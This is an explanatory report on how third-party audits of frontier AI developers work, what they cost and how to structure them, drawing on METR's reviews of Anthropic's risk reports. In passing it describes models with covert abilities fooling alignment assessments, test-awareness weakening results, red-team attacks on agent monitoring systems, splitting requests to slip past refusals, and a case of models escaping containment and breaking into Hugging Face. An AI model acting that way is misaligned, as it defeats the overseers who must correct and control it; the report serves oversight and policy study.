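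In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe through sabotage (METR, 2026). METR noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that there might be more. It also thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results.

### Breaking a safety policy into smaller claims

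Separating claims, arguments and evidence, as safety engineers do, works for practices as well as for models. Suppose a company says that it follows its safety policy. The policy requires staff to test every new model for dangerous abilities, a committee to review the results before release, and a filter to block requests for help with weapons. An auditor could divide the company's claim like this:

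| Smaller claim | What the auditor is asking | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The policy requires a test and a review before every release | Does the rule exist? | The policy, its earlier versions and the committee's terms of reference |
| Staff tested all 12 models released this year | Did people follow it? | Dated test logs, compared with the release records |
| The committee saw the results before it decided | Did people follow it? | Minutes, messages and separate interviews with members |
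| The test would reveal a dangerous ability | Did it work? | Repeats of some tests, and new tests by outside experts |
| The filter stops most requests for help with weapons | Did it work? | Attempts to get past the filter, sampled traffic logs and incident reports |

An auditor can usually establish in a few hours of reading that a rule exists. Earlier versions of the rule matter because a company could break it and then rewrite it.

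Checking whether people followed the rule takes longer, but the number of cases is often small. If the company released 12 models and skipped the review for one, an auditor who examines six releases has a 50% chance of finding the gap, so the auditor should examine all 12. Sampling is more useful for routine decisions. Suppose staff changed the filter 600 times in a year and skipped the required approval for six of the changes. The auditor needs to check about 235 changes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six. At ten minutes each, that takes about 39 hours. The auditor should draw the sample from the software's own record of changes, because a sample drawn from the folder of approvals would never include a change that nobody approved.

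Interviews can reveal what documents leave out. Minutes may record that a committee "reviewed the test results", while its members say they received 200 pages an hour before the meeting. But people may be reluctant to criticise their employer to an auditor, so their answers are most useful as leads to follow up in the records.

Whether a practice worked is usually the most expensive question to answer, because the auditor has to test the practice itself. For example, a record that staff carried out an alignment assessment shows only that they followed the rule. To find out whether the assessment can catch a saboteur, someone has to build saboteurs and plant them, as in Anthropic's experiment. A company can also comply fully with a weak rule, as New York City's hiring law allows.

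After checking the smaller claims, the auditor has to decide whether together they support the broad one. A structured argument that they do, with evidence for each step, is called a safety case. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses a similar structure for the risk that a model's aims might conflict with its developer's in high-stakes settings. It makes eight main claims and divides some of them further. One main claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and another is that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The second claim rests partly on Anthropic's alignment assessment, so its strength depends on how often such assessments detect misalignment when it is present.

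If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims and an auditor is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. An argument is stronger when one claim can make up for the failure of another. For example, Anthropic claims that its safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if its assessment missed severe misalignment in a model. But a model with strong covert abilities might both fool the assessment and get around the safeguards. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with the claim about covert abilities, because the assessment and the safeguards both depend on it.

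### Correct findings that mislead

Even if every smaller claim is true, the auditor may have examined the wrong things. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which the auditor reaches a correct conclusion about one part of a company and applies it to the whole. They describe four ways this can happen.

Portfolio blindness occurs when an auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system and overlooks riskier ones. A company might have a well-protected public chatbot, a version with fewer restrictions for a government customer, and a research model that only its staff can use. Readers of an accurate report on the chatbot would learn nothing about the other two.

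Configuration drift can make a finding out of date even when the model's weights stay the same. The company may relax a filter, connect the model to a new tool or send some users' requests to a different model. A chatbot that was harmless when it could only write text may be able to delete files a month later.

Sometimes each part is safe but the combination isn't, which Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. A model might refuse to plan a cyberattack but answer a series of innocent-looking questions whose answers add up to a plan. Conversely, strong controls can make a system safe even if the model inside it has dangerous abilities.

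A boundary mismatch occurs when a company protects its public product well but its internal systems badly. The company may require passwords, limit how many requests users can send and monitor the product for abuse, but a thief who copies the weights from a poorly protected training server can run the model without any of these measures. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

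To avoid these errors, the auditor needs a list of all the company's models, a way to learn about changes, tests of complete systems, and access to the internal network, all of which add to the cost. An auditor who can't afford this can still produce an honest report by naming the system, version and date, and saying that the conclusion applies only to those.

### How sure can an auditor be?

Financial auditors have standard terms for how much work supports their conclusions. For limited assurance, an accountant mainly questions managers and looks for figures that don't make sense, then reports that nothing has come to light to suggest that the accounts are wrong. For reasonable assurance, the accountant also tests individual transactions, examines the company's controls and asks outsiders, such as its banks, to confirm the company's statements. The accountant then gives a positive opinion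 that the accounts are fair. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the audit can miss a carefully concealed fraud.

Brundage and colleagues adapt this idea in four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, chains of thought, logits, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed systems, differences between documents and practice, deliberate concealment |
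| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, sampled logs, safety cases, decision records, staff interviews | Carelessness, selective reporting of good results, broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware |
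| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mostly on evidence gathered directly, but still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company isn't trying to deceive anyone. AAL-3 is meant to catch most deception, and AAL-4 is meant to satisfy even a rival state that expects cheating. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit would cost from a few hundred thousand dollars at AAL-1 to several million a year at the highest level.

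An AAL-1 conclusion resembles limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues give the example of auditors reporting that, in three weeks of testing, they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The AAL-2 example is a positive statement that the auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that staff had followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professions wouldn't consider an AAL-1 engagement an audit.

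In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 with more investment, but called both dates uncertain. The date for AAL-4 looks optimistic because the top two levels rely on methods such as proof of training, compute accounting and hardware attestation, many of which are still at the pilot stage.

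The levels are a proposal, and nobody has measured how often auditors at each level find real problems. One way to find out would be to plant faults in a company's records and systems, with its managers' consent.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. The first, in October 2025, covered a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

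In its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR had seen the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions. But METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence an auditor doesn't have before a release.

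METR's (2026) review shows that a conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is poor. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the survey had too few participants, overly coarse answer options and badly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

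A small survey can't support a strong conclusion even when everyone agrees. Suppose 20 employees answer and none thinks the model could do a researcher's job. If they are a random sample, up to 14% of their colleagues could still think so, at 95% confidence. If one of the 20 "no" answers is really a blank, the true result could be 19 to 1. Even a perfect survey would measure only what employees believe, and METR's earlier research showed that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

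METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion from the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough, as did the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. An auditor who checked only Anthropic's reasoning would have rejected a claim that was probably true.

Later in the year, METR got much deeper access. It assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using employee interviews and internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI was responsible for much of the increase. METR also compared the August risk report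 with a private version and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Readers of the public risk report would have had little chance of discovering this.

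Readers also can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR was allowed to say what kinds of evidence were missing and whether its conclusions depended on them.

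*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a shallower review published in October, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report. The reviewers saw only what Anthropic had chosen to write down, but readers could see all of the reviewers' reasoning because Anthropic did not use its power to veto or redact the review. An auditor with deeper access learns more, but the relying party may have less evidence to examine and have to take more on the auditor's word. A second auditor with the same access could reduce this problem by privately checking the first one's judgement.

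In October 2026, Anthropic voluntarily gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and roughly the access that its own risk assessors have. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the researchers can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This access goes well beyond AAL-1 but falls short of AAL-3, in which the auditor can examine anything.

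### Does a broad claim always cost more to check?

Broad claims tend to be expensive because they cover more cases, but breadth is a poor guide to the price. The times below are rough illustrations, except for the third, which allows three minutes of expert reading per answer:

| Claim | What would settle it | Auditor's time |
|---|---|---|
| "Our committee reviewed this model before release" | Minutes, the test report and two interviews | A day |
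| "Every model we released this year had that review" | The same records for 12 releases | Two or three weeks |
| "Fewer than one in a million answers to these requests is harmful" | About 3 million answers, all harmless | 150,000 hours |
| "Our model has no harmful hidden aim" | No known method | Unlimited |

The second claim is far cheaper to check than the third, even though it covers a whole company's conduct for a year and the third covers only one property of one model. This is because the second claim involves only 12 cases, each of which leaves a record, while the third requires the auditor to create the evidence by running millions of tests.

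A broad claim can also be easy to disprove. If a company says that it always follows its safety policy, an employee with an email about a skipped review can refute the claim in an afternoon, while a year of auditing may not be enough to confirm it. Protecting employees who report problems is therefore an inexpensive addition to an audit, although a lack of reports is only weak evidence that the company follows its policy.

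The low prices in the first two rows depend on honest records. A company that skipped a review meeting could fabricate the record of it afterwards, and an auditor who suspects this has to examine computer logs, compare messages and question people separately. If the company had sent a digital fingerprint of each document to an outside body on the day it was written, the auditor could detect backdating within minutes, though this wouldn't prove that anyone at the meeting had read the test results.

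## What do third-party audits cost, and how much checking is worth buying?

Few auditors of AI companies publish their fees. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually negotiate a separate contract with each outside assessor, and that the public rarely sees the terms. Most available figures are therefore estimates of what an audit might cost, or budgets of organisations that also do other work. These rough figures still help to show when an audit is likely to be worth its price.

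### Estimates and budgets

Brundage and colleagues estimated prices for their four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, and called the uncertainty very high. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated the cost of checking one high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants. Kahn (2026) reported AVERI's budget in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, and METR announced its funding in August 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an investment by Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture.

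| What the money is for | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 audit, lasting weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Estimate |
| AAL-2 audit, lasting several months | $1 million or more | Estimate |
| AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit, with continuous access | Several million dollars a year | Estimate |
| Check of one high-risk system under the EU's AI Act | €3,000 to €7,500 | Estimate |
| AVERI's 14 staff for two years | $13 million, of which it had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 | Budget |
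| METR's research and assessments | About $71 million | Donors' commitments over six months |
| Evaluation work by Anthropic and Accenture | At least $1 billion each over five years | Planned investment |

None of these figures is a fee an auditor has charged, but some can be used to check others. AVERI's budget is about $464,000 per employee per year. At that rate, the AAL-1 estimate would cover four people for roughly two to four months, which fits the audit length Brundage and colleagues have in mind. AVERI is a think tank and doesn't carry out audits, so an auditing firm's costs may differ.

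A narrow investigation can be much cheaper. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research also found new weaknesses. At AVERI's cost per employee, three weeks of work comes to about $27,000 for one person and $54,000 for two, excluding computing and the time of the companies' own staff.

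The European estimate is low because it covers one system instead of a whole company. The Commission assumed that an average high-risk system costs about €170,000 to supply, so the check would add roughly 2% to 4% to that cost. For most high-risk uses, the Act lets the supplier do the check itself, so the estimate is a poor guide to what an independent auditor would charge a frontier developer.

The largest figures are even less useful for estimating the price of an audit. METR's $71 million also pays for research and for investigating incidents. According to CNBC (2026), METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and has fewer than 50 full-time staff. At AVERI's cost per employee, $71 million would support 50 people for about three years. Anthropic and Accenture's combined $2 billion averages $400 million a year, enough to buy 400 AAL-2 audits at $1 million each. But the companies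 describe it as an investment in capacity, which could include hiring, training and tools.

Automation may lower these prices, but Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the harm from a missed problem grows, which could cancel the saving.

### Who should pay the auditor?

A developer can pay its auditor directly. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, makes the largest online platforms pay for their own yearly audits. This spares taxpayers the expense, but an auditor who depends on a client's money has a reason to please that client. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe other conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in the company or hoping to work there later. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron,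 from which it also earned millions in consulting fees.

Anthropic is paying directly for Accenture's evaluators, who will test its models and safeguards from inside the company. It says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, but that the work is too urgent to wait. The two companies also have other business together. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that they were forming a business group to help companies adopt its Claude models, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use them.

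On the day Anthropic announced its evaluation deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture doesn't seem to meet that condition. Its evaluators may still do honest and competent work, but a cautious relying party would want someone without such business to check the most important findings.

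METR relies on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, although the companies it assesses give it a significant amount of free access to their models. AVERI has a looser rule and has accepted donations from non-executive employees of frontier companies. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

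An unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for access. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating how the company's models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, but it needed OpenAI's cooperation to do the work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports concern among researchers that developers can influence reviews by restricting publication and controlling access to information. Anthropic has given up its veto over what METR's embedded team publishes. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

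Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, an auditor who interviews OpenAI's staff will have to consider that some may be holding back.

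Companies could instead pay into a common fund that an independent body uses to hire auditors. Koivula and Tlaie point to the origins of Germany's TÜV inspection organisations. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Pooling doesn't remove the industry's influence altogether, because the companies may still control the fund. But if they have to pay regardless of what the auditor finds and can't choose who audits them, no single company can reward a lenient auditor.

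*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested a system like this. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and arranged for others to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

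The experiment is strong evidence that the way an audit market works affects what auditors report. But it changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Measurements of chimney smoke are also easier to repeat than assessments of a company's safety practices.

Governments can pay for audits or carry them out themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in American industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They rated the cost of verifying that a company followed the rules by how intrusive the procedure was. Public bodies tended to be more involved where verification was costly, the information was sensitive, or the risks were uncertain or could harm outsiders. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge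 it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under public oversight.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. They think private firms under public oversight may be more efficient at black-box tests and at audits of security and governance. The study describes how industries divide this work in only nine cases, and it doesn't show whether the division improves safety. It suggests that the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees to audit AI. At an assumed $250,000 each, 300 employees would cost $75 million a year, which Stein and colleagues would fund from both public money and industry fees.

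### A market of licensed verifiers

Some policymakers want private firms to do most of the checking under government licence. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* makes the case for these firms, which it calls independent verification organisations (IVOs). The government would set the safety outcomes AI systems must achieve, and licensed IVOs would compete to verify whether they do. Developers that passed would earn a trusted label and clearer legal protection.

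Supporters of this arrangement argue that governments can't keep up with the technology, that companies can't be trusted to assess themselves, and that competing IVOs would have a reason to hire experts and invent better tests. Fathom also wants IVOs to examine the models with their own methods, instead of only confirming that a developer did what it said. Fathom is the main advocate of IVOs and helped draft the bill in Congress that would create them, so its claim that opinion is converging on the idea deserves some caution.

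The policy analyst Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that if developers can choose their verifier, one that does more than the legal minimum will be slower and more expensive than its rivals, and will lose clients. Scholl compares IVOs with the agencies that rated bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings, and if one agency hesitated to give the top grade, the bank could go to a more compliant one. The government had certified the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were too small to threaten the agencies' survival.

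Scholl argues that some buyers of AI may prefer a lenient verifier because they want new features sooner, and because outsiders would bear much of the harm if something went wrong. In this they would differ from someone buying a building, who wants it to comply with the fire code.

Assigning verifiers to developers at random would stop developers from shopping for lenient ones. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. The Gujarat experiment suggests a partial answer, which is to have someone recheck a sample of the verifiers' work and give more assignments to those who did well, so that they compete on accuracy. This works only if a regulator can recognise good work soon after it is done, which is much easier for emissions than for the risk of a catastrophe.

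Fathom concedes part of the point. It thinks participation should be compulsory where the potential harm is catastrophic, and that a competitive market is better suited to voluntary checks on lesser harms. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether anyone would supervise the verifiers well enough. Brundage and colleagues propose a supervisory body modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. It would have the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

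### What laws and pledges ask auditors to verify

In September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Each company decides what the evaluator examines, so it could keep the pledge with a three-week test of one product or with years of continuous access.

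The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would be more demanding. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that an independent organisation would have to judge whether a developer's safety protocols are rigorous enough, based on "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk". Developers would also have to publish reports on their models and disclose safety incidents. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill.

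Nobody can price an audit against that standard until someone defines an acceptable level. An auditor could estimate the work if a regulator translated the standard into a list of tests and required safeguards. But no budget would be large enough to establish that the chance of a catastrophe was below one in a million, because nobody can measure such a chance directly.

In September 2026, Governor Newsom of California signed SB 813, which establishes a framework for IVOs, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Relying parties can use the register to identify auditors, but it doesn't verify any developer's claim. In May, Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in which independent experts will check whether products meet safety outcomes set by the state. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

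The proposals also differ in what happens after a bad result. Fathom compared three of them in June 2026, including an earlier draft of the federal bill. In all three, the standards would involve the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body.

| Proposal | What CAISI would set | What the government could do about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan's June draft | Safety outcomes | Attorneys general could ask a court to stop it or impose penalties |
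| Anthropic's framework | Safety outcomes | Block or deter its release |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The method of auditing | Give advice |

OpenAI's blueprint would also have let developers hire their own auditors without requiring a government licence. The company later supported the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement, which suggests that it has at least partly accepted a stricter arrangement.

### When is an audit worth its price?

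An audit is worth buying if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. Suppose a relying party would otherwise trust a claim that has a probability q of being false. Acting on it if it is false would cost L. The audit has a probability d of exposing a false claim and a probability f of wrongly rejecting a true one, in which case the relying party gives up a benefit of B. The most it should pay is:

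qdL − (1 − q)fB

A hospital considering a medical chatbot might face a 10% chance that the developer's claim about its accuracy is false. Using an inaccurate chatbot would cost the hospital $5 million, while an accurate one would bring it $1 million in benefits. An audit that catches a false claim 60% of the time and rejects a true one 5% of the time would, on average, save the hospital $300,000 in losses and cost it $45,000 in lost benefits. The audit is therefore worth $255,000 to the hospital, which is less than the lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit.

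If ten such hospitals want the same chatbot, the audit is worth $2.55 million to them together. But each would rather read the results of an audit that another hospital paid for. This is a good reason to pool funding or to let one organisation that bears many of the losses buy the audit. Kahn reports that AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, expects insurers to push for audits, and an insurer covering all ten hospitals would have reason to do so.

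A more thorough audit isn't always a better purchase. The table below compares three audits for the ten hospitals. The first two prices come from the estimates above, with the middle of the range used for AAL-1. The third price, $3 million for a year at AAL-3, is an assumption. The detection rates are invented, because nobody has measured them.

| Audit | Price | False claims caught | Expected losses avoided | Net benefit after false alarms and price |
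|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $450,000 | 60% | $3 million | $2.1 million |
| AAL-2 | $1 million | 80% | $4 million | $2.55 million |
| AAL-3 | $3 million | 90% | $4.5 million | $1.05 million |

All three are better than no audit, but the hospitals should buy AAL-2. Moving up to AAL-3 would cost another $2 million and avoid only another $500,000 in losses. If the possible loss were ten times larger, moving up would avoid another $5 million and be worth the cost. The right amount of checking therefore depends on whether each extra check avoids more in losses than it costs, and a buyer who only asks whether the whole audit pays for itself may buy too much.

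When an accident would be catastrophic, even a small reduction in its probability can justify an expensive audit. A $1 million audit is worth its price if it lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident by one in 10,000, but it is worth only $10,000 if it lowers the chance by one in a million. Nobody can currently tell which figure is closer to the truth, so people who agree about the price of the audit and the size of the disaster can still disagree about whether to buy the audit. The case for buying is stronger when the audit might find a specific fault that the developer can fix, as METR's three-week exercises did.

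The calculation also assumes that the relying party will act on the result. An audit that finishes after a release can't prevent harm the model has already done. If the government can only give advice and the developer will release the model regardless, even a perfect audit may prevent very little harm, although customers can still use the findings to protect themselves.

### How often does an auditor have to check?

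Audits can also be useful when they find nothing, because a company that expects a check may decide not to lie. Suppose a developer would gain G from a false claim. Let a be the probability of an audit, d the probability that the audit exposes the lie, and F the penalty. Lying doesn't pay if:

a × d × F > G

If a developer gains $10 million by lying, the audit exposes half of all lies and the penalty is $50 million, auditors have to check more than 40% of the time to make lying unprofitable. If the developer also has to give back the gain when caught, it stands to lose $60 million, and checking a little more than a third of the time is enough. At $1 million per audit, auditing a company at random in 40% of years costs an average of $400,000 a year, compared with $1 million for auditing it every year.

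The fines in existing laws give very different results. California's 2025 law on frontier models forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table uses the same 50% chance of detection and a single fine at the maximum.

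| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain deterred if audits are certain | Audit probability needed to deter a gain of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | Impossible |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | Impossible |
| EU, developer with a turnover of €100 million | €15 million | €7.5 million | Impossible |
| EU, developer with a turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | €300 million | 3.3% |

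The American fines are too small to deter a large developer by themselves, however often auditors check. The maximum European fine could deter a company with €20 billion in turnover, but regulators may not impose it. If the Commission typically imposed a tenth of the maximum, the audit probability needed to deter the company would rise from 3.3% to 33%.

Companies have more to lose than fines. A 30-day court-ordered delay to a product that earns $5 million in profit a day would cost the company $150 million. Auditors would then need to check only about 13% of the time to deter the $10 million lie, so the power to stop a release is valuable even if nobody uses it. The threat of losing customers or insurance could also deter lying.

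The same calculation applies to auditors. Scholl mentions that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000. Suppose an AI auditor would lose a $600,000-a-year contract by being strict. If leniency carries a 10% chance of a fine that size, the expected penalty is $74,500, about an eighth of one year's fee. Fear of losing its reputation would have to provide the rest of the deterrent, and Scholl doubts that it would, because governments are reluctant to let large accounting firms fail.

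Deterrence works only on companies that know they are breaking the rules. A developer that sincerely but wrongly believes its model is safe isn't lying, and higher fines won't correct its mistake. An occasional check with a large penalty may therefore be enough for a claim about whether a meeting took place, but for a claim about a model's behaviour, somebody has to test the model each time.

### Which claims should an auditor check first?

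Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) considers agreements in which one party knows how much money there is to share and the other has to pay to find out. Suppose an investor funds a business whose profits only the owner can see. The investor can save money by setting a fixed repayment and inspecting the books only if the owner claims to be unable to pay it, rather than every year. An owner who pays in full gains nothing by lying about the profits, so the investor doesn't need to check them.

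An AI auditor can use the same reasoning. If a developer tells a regulator that its model is dangerous enough to need strict safeguards, the statement is probably sincere, because it costs the developer money. The auditor should check claims that a model falls below the threshold for those safeguards, since these save the developer money. With investors, a developer may want its model to seem extremely capable, so an auditor working for them should check claims of great ability.

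Townsend also showed that checking at random can be cheaper than always checking after a suspicious report. Both methods require the checker to keep its promise to check. Once audits have persuaded companies to tell the truth, each new audit will probably find nothing, and whoever pays for the audits will be tempted to stop. Companies that notice can start lying again. A law or contract that fixes the probability of an audit in advance makes it harder to stop. Townsend's model also assumes that an inspection always reveals the truth, which an AI audit may fail to do.

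Checking some claims can make a company neglect work that isn't checked. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). When someone has several tasks and is rewarded for the ones that are easy to measure, they shift effort away from the others. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity or teaching pupils to express themselves.

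Suppose a developer has ten safety engineers. Some train its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, which auditors test, and the rest protect its servers from thieves, which nobody audits. Each extra engineer on a task adds less than the one before, so let the benefit of each task equal the square root of the number of engineers on it. With five on each, the total benefit is about 4.47. If the company moves four engineers from security to refusals to impress the auditor, readers of the audit report would see the benefit from refusals rise by 34%, from 2.24 to 3, but they would not see the total benefit fall by 11%, to 4.

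Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when only one task can be measured, it can be best to reward it only weakly. For AI audits, this means being careful about attaching large payments or legal protection to a single score. Another option is to audit more areas, which costs more unless the auditor chooses among them at random. An auditor who randomly picks one of five areas each year, without warning the company, does about as much work as one who always examines the same area. But each area then has only a 20% chance of being audited in any year, so the penalty has to be five times as large to deter the same lie.
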